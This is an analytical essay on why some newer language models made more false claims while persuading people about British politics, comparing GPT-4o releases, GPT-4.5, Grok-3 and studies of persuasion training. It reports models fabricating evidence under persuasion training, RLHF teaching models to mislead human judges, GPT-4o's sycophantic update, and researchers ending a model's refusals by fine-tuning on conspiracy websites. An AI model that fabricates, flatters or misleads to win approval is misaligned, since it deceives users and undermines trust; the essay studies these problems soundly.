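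Accuracy comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, because a strict or lenient checker affects all the models in a study, even if not always equally. In both studies that tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o (August 2024) together, GPT-4.5, the larger model, was less accurate, by 10 points in one and 8 in the other. Comparing GPT-4.5's 81% in Study 3 with GPT-4o's 80% in Study 2 would give the misleading impression that GPT-4.5 was at least as accurate.

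The August release still allows comparisons between the two studies, though with some extra uncertainty. It was 3 points below GPT-3.5 in Study 2, and the March release was 12.5 points below the August release in Study 3. Adding the two differences puts the March release about 16 points below GPT-3.5, and the same method puts Grok-3 about 23 points below. For GPT-4.5 the method gives a gap of 11 points, compared with the 13 points that the researchers measured directly. That agreement is encouraging, but it tests the method on only one model.

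### Whether newer models were worse

All three of the 2025 models were less accurate than the August 2024 release of GPT-4o in every study that tested them together. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as a concerning decline among the most recent and largest frontier models. That is a fair description of those models, but the evidence that newer models are generally less accurate is much weaker.

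Accuracy showed little sign of declining before 2025. GPT-4o (August 2024) was about as accurate as GPT-3.5, despite being newer and much larger. In Study 1, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate (85% compared with 83%) and slightly more persuasive than Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B-chat, a smaller developer-trained model from earlier in 2024.

Accuracy didn't follow release date among the 2025 models either. The March release of GPT-4o was the newest of the three, but in Study 3 its accuracy rate of 76% fell between GPT-4.5's 81% and Grok-3's 69%. Model size doesn't explain the order either. Grok-3 had the highest estimated compute and the lowest accuracy, but GPT-4.5 had more than five times the estimated compute of the March release of GPT-4o and was more accurate. The two releases of GPT-4o differed in accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, with no known difference in size.

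The pattern fits better with a change in how companies trained their models around the start of 2025, which could have affected some models more than others. Three models from two companies are too few to establish this. If training rather than release date caused the decline, a company could reverse it in its next release by changing its training again.

### Grok-3 was inaccurate without being especially persuasive

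The University of Oxford's press release about the results, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, says that more persuasive models tend to give less accurate information. OpenAI's three models in Study 3 fit this pattern. The August release of GPT-4o was the most accurate and the least persuasive, the March release was the least accurate and the most persuasive, and GPT-4.5 was in between on both.

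Grok-3 does not fit this pattern. It was the least accurate of the four models, but its persuasive effect of 9.1 points was well below the March release's 11.8. It was not clearly more persuasive than the August release of GPT-4o, which was 20 points more accurate. Adding Grok-3 to the three OpenAI models changes the correlation between persuasion and accuracy from almost −1 to about −0.2. Neither correlation is very informative with so few models, but the change shows how much the simple version of the trade-off depends on which models the researchers tested.

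Grok-3 made 13 claims per conversation under the other seven prompts and 35 under the information prompt, more than any other model in the study. By comparing prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim is associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. Under the other seven prompts, Grok-3 made ten more claims than the August release of GPT-4o. At that rate it should have been 3 points more persuasive, but the actual difference was about half a point. Under the information prompt, it made 24 more claims than that release and should have been 7 points more persuasive, but the actual difference was 1.4 points.

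The same calculation works much better for the March release of GPT-4o. Under the information prompt, that release made 17 more claims than the August one, which predicts a lead of 5.1 points. Its actual lead was 5.0. Under the other prompts, its extra claims predict about 2 points of its 3.3-point lead. High claim density therefore went with more persuasion for this model but did very little for the other.

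Grok-3 may have been less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the March release of GPT-4o because so many of its additional claims were false. Under the information prompt, all three models made roughly 16 or 17 true claims per conversation, but GPT-4.5 made about 6 false claims, the March release about 11 and Grok-3 about 19. GPT-4.5 and the March release were almost equally persuasive, at 15.5 and 15.4 points, while Grok-3 scored 11.8. On these figures, neither Grok-3 nor the March release became more persuasive by making more false claims than GPT-4.5.

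A regression of persuasion on the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones, across all the conditions in Study 3, is consistent with this. Each accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points of additional persuasion. For inaccurate claims, the estimate was 0.30 points lower (95% interval 0.08 to 0.51), which leaves almost no gain. The regression is not independent support for the argument about Grok-3, because the data include Grok-3's conversations. In Study 2, which did not include Grok-3, the estimated difference had the same sign but was too imprecise to rule out zero.

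Grok-3 may also have given people too much to take in. Under the information prompt it made about six checkable claims per message, compared with about four for the March release of GPT-4o, and people may stop absorbing claims at that rate, whether or not they are true. Participants also sent Grok-3 slightly fewer messages and left before the final questions a little more often (4.5%, compared with 3.0% for the March release). Grok-3's style or the way it answered objections may also have mattered. The published averages can't separate these explanations.

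OpenAI's fact-checking model may have been too strict with claims from Grok-3, a competitor's model, making Grok-3 look less accurate than it was. This would not affect the persuasion result, which comes from participants' answers. If Grok-3's claims were more accurate than the checker judged, false claims are less likely to explain its modest persuasive effect, and it is more puzzling that its 35 claims did not persuade people more.

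Low accuracy therefore does not make a model persuasive by itself. Llama-3.1-8B's results in Study 2 had already suggested this, but a small model might persuade poorly because it writes poorly, and that explanation is harder to apply to Grok-3. Under the information prompt, GPT-4.5 was as persuasive as the March release of GPT-4o while making about 40% fewer false claims, so at least some of the March release's inaccuracy was unnecessary for its persuasive effect.

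## What training a model to persuade does to its accuracy

The two releases of GPT-4o suggest that post-training can change a model's accuracy considerably. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between them, so experiments in which researchers do the training themselves are better evidence about causes. In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues used two methods to train two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, to persuade. One method made the models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, while the other made them more accurate and had no clear effect on persuasion.

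### The two methods

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write like a set of example conversations by training it to predict their text. The examples came from the first study. The researchers dropped all conversations with the six weakest models, which had persuaded people less than a single written message from GPT-4o did. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final agreement from their initial opinion, the issue, their demographics and similar information. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people ended up furthest above the prediction. For example, if someone was predicted to finish at 55 and finished at 80, their conversation was probably kept. The researchers used 9,270 of the 10,302 selected conversations for training and the rest for testing. The Llama models, which had already been trained on UltraChat, went through the training examples three times.

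The reward model leaves the persuading model as it is and chooses among its replies. To build it, the researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first study and cut each one off after every turn, so a seven-turn conversation became seven examples. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict four things from each example:

- how far the whole conversation would move the participant
- whether the participant would give the latest message a thumbs-up
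- what the participant would write next
- how the participant would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy

The reward model used only the first prediction to choose replies. The other three were there to stop it from memorising its training examples. It chose from 12 drafts per turn in the second study and from 20 in the third.

Neither method took accuracy into account, because the researchers had not yet started the fact-checking when the second study began.

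### More persuasion from one method, more accuracy from the other

Participants in this part of the study talked to one of four versions of a Llama model: unmodified, with fine-tuning, with the reward model, or with both. The table gives each method's average effect across the two models, with 95% intervals. A claim again counts as accurate if it scored above 50.

| | Reward model | Fine-tuning |
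|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | +0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) |
| Accuracy rate (points) | −2.22 (−3.13 to −1.31) | +4.89 (3.99 to 5.80) |
| Claims per conversation | +1.15 (1.00 to 1.31) | +0.42 (0.26 to 0.58) |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about the same as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Someone with a small free model and enough conversation data could therefore make it about as persuasive as a commercial model from the previous year.

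The reward model reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also increased the number of claims. Suppose a model makes 5 claims per conversation and 75% of them are accurate, so 1.25 are false. This is roughly where the Llama models started. With the reward model, it would make 6.15 claims, about 73% of them accurate, and false claims would rise by about a third, to 1.7. With fine-tuning, it would make 5.42 claims, but about 80% would be accurate, so false claims would fall to 1.1.

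The extra claims explain little of the reward model's success. From comparing prompts, the researchers estimate that each additional claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 more claims should add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. The reward model must mostly have picked replies that were better in other ways, such as choosing a more relevant fact or answering an objection more directly. This is reason to doubt that persuasion training has to work by adding claims, although the researchers stress how closely persuasion and claim density rise together.

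Adding the average effects of the two methods suggests that using both would make these models about 2.6 points more persuasive and about 2.7 points more accurate than the unmodified versions, even though the training never rewarded accuracy. The researchers tested whether the effects on persuasion add up and found no sign that they don't. They report no such test for accuracy, so the accuracy figure is less certain.

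### Why the methods had different effects

A fine-tuned model imitates everything in its examples, including traits unrelated to persuasion, so it matters who wrote them. Judging by the sample sizes, about three quarters of the conversations eligible for selection were with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. In the first study, that model had an accuracy rate of 85%, compared with 74% for the largest Llama model, but the two were about equally persuasive. A Llama model that learned to argue like GPT-4o therefore had more to gain in accuracy than in persuasion. It may have picked up GPT-4o's habits about which claims to make and how precisely to state them. Hackenburg and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits their results.

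It also fits the difference between the two Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B started out much less persuasive than GPT-4o, and fine-tuning raised its persuasive effect by 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. Both gains could be due to chance.

Fine-tuning had another disadvantage as a way to teach persuasion. How much one conversation changes someone's mind depends a great deal on the person, so many of the conversations selected for fine-tuning were probably ordinary ones with people who were ready to change their minds. The fine-tuned model was trained only on successes, so it couldn't learn what distinguished them from failures, whereas the reward model was trained on both.

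If the source of the examples matters, fine-tuning a model on its own most successful messages should not bring the same gain in accuracy. El and Zou (2025) did something close to this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Moloch's Bargain*. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different characters, chose between the messages in each pair, and El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the winners. They then used GPT-4o to flag messages that misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

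The share of election messages with disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.0% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. For social media posts, the share rose from 1.7% to 4.0% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 6.6% for Llama. These are shares of messages, so they are not comparable with accuracy rates. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms, but they suggest that copying successful messages doesn't improve accuracy by itself.

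The reward model has a different weakness. If it gives the highest score to a draft with an impressive but false statistic, the participant sees that draft. But it can only select from drafts the persuading model has written, which limits the damage. If the persuading model produces a certain kind of reply once in a thousand drafts and writes 12 drafts per turn, that kind of reply will be available in about 1.2% of turns. Even a reward model that always preferred it could not select it more often than that.

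### Smaller effects on the companies' models

The researchers also applied the reward model to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, most of which they could not fine-tune because the companies keep them closed. It had no effect on persuasion in the second study (−0.08 points) and increased it slightly in the third (+0.80). The pooled gain was 0.63 points (interval 0.21 to 1.05), about a quarter of the gain for the Llama models.

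Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' training makes a model's replies more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. If all 20 drafts make the same argument with the same figures, picking the best changes little. They also think their results understate what a reward model could do, because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same prompt. A reward model that could choose between, say, a story and a list of statistics would have more variety, but it might also reduce accuracy more, since it could favour the fact-heavy replies that were least accurate in the newest models.

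The accuracy rate fell by 1.2 points in the second study and 0.3 in the third, and both falls could be due to chance. This isn't good evidence that persuasion training doesn't make the companies' models less accurate. Among the Llama models, accuracy fell by just under one point for each point of persuasion the reward model added. At that ratio, accuracy would have fallen by 0.8 points in the third study, which is within that study's interval (−1.08 to 0.47). The reward model had too little effect on the companies' models for the experiment to detect a fall of that size.

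### All the persuasive settings together

Somebody who wanted to persuade as many people as possible would combine the most persuasive model, prompt and training. To estimate the result, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts persuasion from all the settings they had varied, including whether the persuading model received information about the participant. They then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect. They predicted each conversation's effect from data that excluded that conversation, to avoid simply selecting people who happened to change their minds.

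| | 500 most persuasive by prediction | Average conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | 15.9 | 9.4 |
| Persuasive effect on people who first disagreed (points) | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| Claims per conversation | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Inaccurate claims | 30.0% | 16.0% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly 6.8 false claims per conversation for the most persuasive settings, over seven times the average of 0.9. True claims more than tripled, from 4.7 to about 16.

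Most of this increase can be explained without persuasion training. In the third study, GPT-4.5 with the information prompt came close to the 500 conversations on persuasion, claims and accuracy, averaged over versions with and without the reward model. The choice of model and prompt alone seems to produce most of the maximum persuasion and most of the false claims.

### Training in stages

In the British experiment, imitating persuasive examples didn't clearly make models more persuasive, but a later experiment, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found that it can. The researchers started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that others had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, which ended the refusals. They then fine-tuned it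 on arguments that the AI company Anthropic had collected for its persuasion research. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which shows a model two arguments for the same claim and trains it to favour the one that had shifted readers' opinions more.

They tested the model after each stage on 835 American adults. Each participant read a short text on each of ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico or the future of the penny. The texts came from one of the three versions of the model or from GPT-4, tailored to the reader in each case, or were neutral one-sentence statements of the proposal. The researchers measured how far people's positions shifted, on a scale that doesn't convert directly into the percentage points used above:

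| Source of the texts | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Neutral statements | 0.056 |
| Model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Model after training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the shift by about 70% over conspiracy training alone, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added almost nothing. Its examples came from the same collection of arguments, so there may have been little left to learn from them.

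Here imitation worked and learning from comparisons did not, which is roughly the opposite of what Hackenburg and colleagues found. The starting points may explain part of the difference, since a small model trained on conspiracy websites has more room to improve at arguing than a model trained on 100,000 ordinary dialogues. Dalmiere and colleagues also trained for ten passes through the examples instead of three, and tested single texts instead of conversations. The result for GPT-4 is a reason for caution, because its tailored texts moved people no further than a bare statement of the proposal, whereas other experiments have found GPT-4 quite persuasive. The researchers also did not preregister the study.

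The experiment measured only persuasion, so it can't show whether the more persuasive versions made more false claims. The researchers also didn't consider truth when choosing their training settings. They had another language model check whether the trained model's answers were coherent, and instructed it to ignore whether they were true. Checking the same texts for accuracy would be valuable, because a model trained on conspiracy websites may well be persuasive but inaccurate.

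### Stronger optimisation

Reinforcement learning can change a model far more than choosing among 12 drafts can. In each round, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts with the highest reward more likely. The next round starts from the changed model, so a rare kind of reply can become the usual one after enough rounds.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the increase in the juror's estimate of guilt over three turns, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and any evidence not on it counted as fabricated.

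Before training, Qwen3-4B raised a sceptical juror's estimate from 10% to 59%, and Qwen3-8B raised it to 47%. After 100 training steps, both models could raise it to about 96%, but fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two tasks they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

The reward counted only the juror's belief, so training could reinforce whichever successful strategy the model happened to find first, honest or dishonest. Across 8,800 trials, fabrication and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly associated with a convinced juror, but so were some honest ones, such as logical argument.

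Wei and colleagues showed the models their own fabricated claims and asked whether each was true. The models recognised some as false, so at least part of the problem was that they were willing to assert claims they could tell were untrue. They mistook other fabrications for the truth, and became worse at recognising them as training went on. They also made more errors when asked in the middle of a trial. Training models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest persuaders. The most effective approach combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean example dialogues and a penalty in the reward for misconduct.

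These results show what strong persuasion training can do, but not how much it would lower accuracy in political conversations. Counts of fabrications are not accuracy rates, and the Qwen model that identified the fabrications also played the juror. Invented evidence may also persuade a simulated juror more easily than it would a person. In the third British study, inaccurate claims were associated with almost no extra persuasion, so a reward based on human reactions might encourage fabrication less.

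### Compared with the gap between the GPT-4o releases

The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 points, about a sixth of the 12.5-point gap between the two releases of GPT-4o. But the March release of GPT-4o was also 3.15 points more persuasive than the August release, so it is fairer to compare accuracy per point of persuasion gained. The March release was about 4 points less accurate for each point it gained, while the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 1. At the Llama models' rate, a 3.15-point gain in persuasion would have lowered accuracy by only about 3 points.

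Hackenburg and colleagues also used their reward model to choose the most persuasive of 20 drafts from the August release. In the third study, the release's persuasive effect rose from 8.6 to 8.9 points, still far below the 11.8 of the unmodified March release. If persuasion training did cause the gap between the two releases, it must have been much stronger than this method.

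## General training choices that could explain the gap

OpenAI's published accounts of how it trained GPT-4o don't mention persuasion, so the 12.5-point drop in accuracy between the August 2024 and March 2025 releases was probably a side effect of training for something else. The company could look for the cause by testing persuasion in versions that differ in a single training step, but its release notes and posts about GPT-4o report no such experiment. Training may have rewarded the model for convincing people, or for guessing when it had little basis for an answer. The March release may also follow instructions more closely and therefore make more claims. Training models to reason before they answer could affect accuracy too, but it is more likely to explain changes in later models than the difference between these two.

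### What OpenAI has disclosed

The entry for 27 March 2025 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* covers better coding, closer attention to detailed instructions, and a clearer, "slightly more concise" style with fewer emojis. It does not mention factual accuracy, either in answering questions or in arguing. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that it expected GPT-4.5 to "hallucinate less" (state fewer plausible falsehoods). Yet Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4.5 less accurate than the August release of GPT-4o both times they compared the two. OpenAI may still have been right about everyday use, since a model that answers questions reliably can be less reliable when it has to find facts to support one side.

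OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times between the two releases. In January 2025, for example, it moved the model's training cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The March release presumably includes the newer text, so the two releases may differ in more than their conversational training. Seven more months of text should, if anything, make a model more accurate about current British politics, but this isn't certain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on new information first reduced its false statements and later increased them.

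The two releases may also have had different users. Hackenburg and colleagues date the older one to 6 August 2024, but the ChatGPT release notes have no entry for that day, so it was probably a version OpenAI offered to developers for use in their own software. The March release ran in ChatGPT itself. If so, the comparison is partly between a model tuned for developers and one tuned for people who chat.

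OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. It fine-tunes a pretrained model on good replies written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI doesn't disclose the weight of each signal. At the time, it used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block a launch. An update that made GPT-4o less accurate could therefore have reached the public even if those tests had detected the decline.

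### Rewarding what people find convincing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company collects people's ratings of many replies, trains a reward model to predict those ratings, and then trains the language model to write replies with high predicted ratings. Raters rarely have time to check every figure. If they can't tell whether a claim is true, a false claim gets the same reward as a true one, and may get a higher reward if it is more striking.

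Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. A version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote short programs. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

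The researchers trained the story model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, which is roughly as much as their human judges tended to check.

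| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more often correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The judges spent at least as much time on the new answers, so they weren't taking less care either. The story model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but people found it more convincing afterward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models answered correctly more often,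 and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the original experiment used ordinary RLHF. They found that the published code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model received none of the story. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then used a newer model, supplied the full stories and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw reward increase while accuracy fell.

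Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. They report that Wen's team defended the missing information as part of the design, because people who evaluate answers in practice often lack information too. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval gives a model some incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong this incentive is in normal training.

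The dispute suggests that approval is a bad reward when the rater can't check an answer against its source. In the rerun with full stories, the reward model could make that comparison, and accuracy rose. With the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. Someone rating a political argument in ChatGPT is usually closer to the shortened-story case, because the report or table behind a statistic isn't on the screen.

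RLHF can also make a model more willing to assert things, regardless of what it knows. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF when it is told that a feature is positive, negative or unknown. When the feature was positive, the share of positive claims rose from 88% to 98%, which is an improvement. But the model also became too positive in other cases, and its assertions increased most where its estimated belief in them was low.

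OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users among the signals OpenAI uses in training. The post is about an update of 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that the update had added a separate reward based on those ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it before its release had liked it.

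Hackenburg and colleagues tested the 27 March release, not the April version with the new reward. However, their third study was running the week of the April version, and programmers reached the March release under a name that pointed to the newest version. OpenAI describes the April update only as a change to ChatGPT. Even if the name had led to the April version, about five of the study's 23 days would have been affected, and that version would have had to be almost 60 points less accurate than the August release to produce the whole gap.

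So the April episode is evidence about OpenAI's methods, and only indirectly about the March release. The analogy is also imperfect, because persuasion means changing people's opinions, whereas *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which people's preferences push a model towards agreeing with them. Still, the episode shows that favouring replies that people like can undermine other goals without the company noticing in time.

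People also liked the March release. It ranked second on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on the day it came out (Willison, 2025). In the persuasion experiment, participants felt they had learned more from it than from the more accurate August release. Neither fact proves that OpenAI trained the model on such preferences. If it did, and if this caused the drop in accuracy, letting raters look up each claim before they vote should reverse the drop.

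### Rewarding guesses

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that tests reward false statements as well. They begin with pre-training, and show that a model will make some false statements even if its training text contains none. Their reasoning is that a model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones can't reliably produce valid ones either. Leaving out some correction terms that are usually small, the relationship is:

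rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones

Half the statements in the sorting test are valid and half are random errors. A model that can't tell somebody's birthday from the other 364 dates will do badly on this test and will also state wrong birthdays. Facts that appear only once in the training text are especially hard. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A figure from one English council's annual report is probably hard for the same reason.

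Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give it no reason to. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence level t and telling the model in the question that a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average:

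p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula). The following example has 100 questions. The model knows the answer to 60 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others:

| Strategy | Correct | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 | Share of answers that are correct |
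|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 70 | −20 | 70% |
| Answer only when sure | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 100% |

When a test has no penalty for wrong answers, guessing raises the model's score by 10 points but makes its answers 30 points less accurate. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined score answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

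According to OpenAI, the January 2025 update to GPT-4o improved its results on two of these nine tests, GPQA and MATH. The company was therefore trying to raise such scores between the two releases. Scores can rise through better knowledge as well as more guessing, so the improvement does not show that the model guessed more. OpenAI had the same incentive to raise scores before August 2024, so this incentive can explain the gap only if it affected training more strongly afterwards.

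Models with the same incentive differ greatly in how much they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test, which calculates how many of the questions a model failed to answer correctly were answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The company calls this share the hallucination rate, but it measures guessing. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports that the rate at the start of November was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Later that month, the company reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting.

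The rate can also change sharply from one release to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of correct answers. A model that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily guess less on the others. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview correctly answered 54% of the questions in an earlier version of the test but guessed on 88% of the rest, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In one snapshot of *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion parameters.

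Differences of this size would be more than enough to produce the gap between the two releases of GPT-4o. Two models that both answer 60% of questions correctly but have guessing rates of 4% and 59% would give wrong answers to about 2% and 24% of all questions. Leaving partial answers aside, 97% of the first model's answers would be correct, compared with 72% of the second's, although the two have equal knowledge.

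The rates depend heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) gives OpenAI's own hallucination rates as 2% for GPT-6 Astra and 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company revised them from 4.2% and 12.2% on launch day. Both companies found a large improvement between the two models, but neither company's figures could be predicted from the other's.

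It is less clear that a habit of guessing on tests carries over to persuasion. When persuading, a model chooses its own facts instead of being asked for a particular one, so it can leave out a number it is unsure of or make a different point. Comparing the companies involved gives faint evidence of a connection. When Artificial Analysis (2025) first ranked models on its test, OpenAI's and xAI's models did well mainly because they gave many correct answers, while Anthropic's did well because they guessed less. OpenAI and xAI also made the three models that had lost accuracy in political conversations, but the models in the ranking were newer.

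If guessing explains the gap, the March release should also give more wrong answers in a plain quiz, on questions where the August release responds with "I don't know." Anyone who still has access to both releases could test this without human participants.

### Following instructions more closely

Of the four candidates, OpenAI announced only better instruction-following for the March release. It specifically mentioned prompts with several requests, and the information prompt is one of these. A model that follows this prompt more fully will make more claims, and the extra claims are likely to be less reliable.

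Hackenburg and colleagues describe the information prompt as a request for lots of high-quality facts. A model can increase the quantity by adding claims, but to ensure quality it must be able to tell which of its facts are sound. Training that makes a model more obedient may therefore increase the number of claims without improving them. This fits the finding that the information prompt lowered accuracy by 16 points in the March release and by only 5 in the August release.

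Following instructions more closely can explain only part of the gap, because the March release was also 11 points less accurate under the other seven prompts, most of which don't ask for facts. Longer replies may not explain the rest, since OpenAI describes the release as slightly more concise, though a shorter reply can still contain more claims.

Training a model on human approval may lead it to make more claims. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange began to write longer replies of lower quality. If people reward replies that seem thorough, a model may learn to list facts whether or not the instructions call for them.

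Making more claims could also explain why the March release was more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and for 75% among developer-trained models. A company that trains a model to be more informative might make it more persuasive without intending to.

In the second study, telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points over the ordinary information prompt, and its persuasive effect did not clearly change (−0.73 points, p = 0.157). This model had received only light conversational training, and one trained more heavily to follow instructions might have fabricated more. Still, asking the March release of GPT-4o for many facts reduced its accuracy far more, even though the prompt did not mention falsehood.

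### Training models to reason

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, usually by rewarding correct final answers. The extra steps can help the model notice a mistake or recall a fact that it can't produce immediately. But if the reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance, the training may also encourage guessing.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning improves accuracy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Counting letters differs from recalling statistics, but *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning also helped models recall facts they had stored. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that reviewers consistently rated o3-pro more accurate than o3. Both use the same underlying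 model, but o3-pro reasons for longer.

Other results show that reasoning does not guarantee caution. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI calls its flagship reasoning model, had a guessing rate of 92%, while MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1% without reasoning. Yet Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of only 4% at its high-effort setting. These models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of reasoning. Kalai and colleagues' scoring argument applies to reasoning models too, since a model that is still unsure after thinking will score better if it guesses.

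Reasoning training does not explain why GPT-4.5 was less accurate, because OpenAI introduced it as a model that works "without reasoning". GPT-4o is not a reasoning model either. OpenAI uses text from existing models, so it might have fine-tuned the March release of GPT-4o on replies from a reasoning model, but it has not said so.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Released models differ in too many ways to show which training choices explain the gap. An experiment would need to post-train one base model in several ways and control the number of claims. Dalmiere and colleagues trained one base model in successive stages, but measured only how far people's attitudes changed.

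Researchers could give copies of an open model the same basic conversational training, then add or leave out each of four further kinds: RLHF with raters who can't look anything up, quizzes with no penalty for mistakes, extra practice in following instructions, and reasoning training. All the combinations make 16 versions. With 300 conversations per version, the researchers could judge each kind of training by comparing 2,400 conversations from versions that had it with 2,400 from versions that didn't, nearly as many as Hackenburg and colleagues had for each unmodified release of GPT-4o.

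Each version would argue under two conditions. In the first, it could make any number of claims. In the second, it would have to make exactly two checkable claims per reply, and a program would reject drafts with more or fewer. The researchers should also assign the topics of those claims, because otherwise one version might choose well-known national figures and another obscure local ones. They would need to record refusals and, as Wei and colleagues did, ask each version afterwards whether its claims were true.

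The candidates predict different results:

| Main cause | Loss of accuracy with claims held equal | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for approval | Remains | Shrinks if raters can look up the claims |
| Reward for guessing | Remains, mainly for precise or obscure facts | More wrong answers in a plain quiz, and fewer once mistakes carry a penalty |
| Closer obedience | Mostly disappears | Largest under the information prompt |
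| Reasoning training | May be a loss or a gain | Changes with how long the same model reasons |

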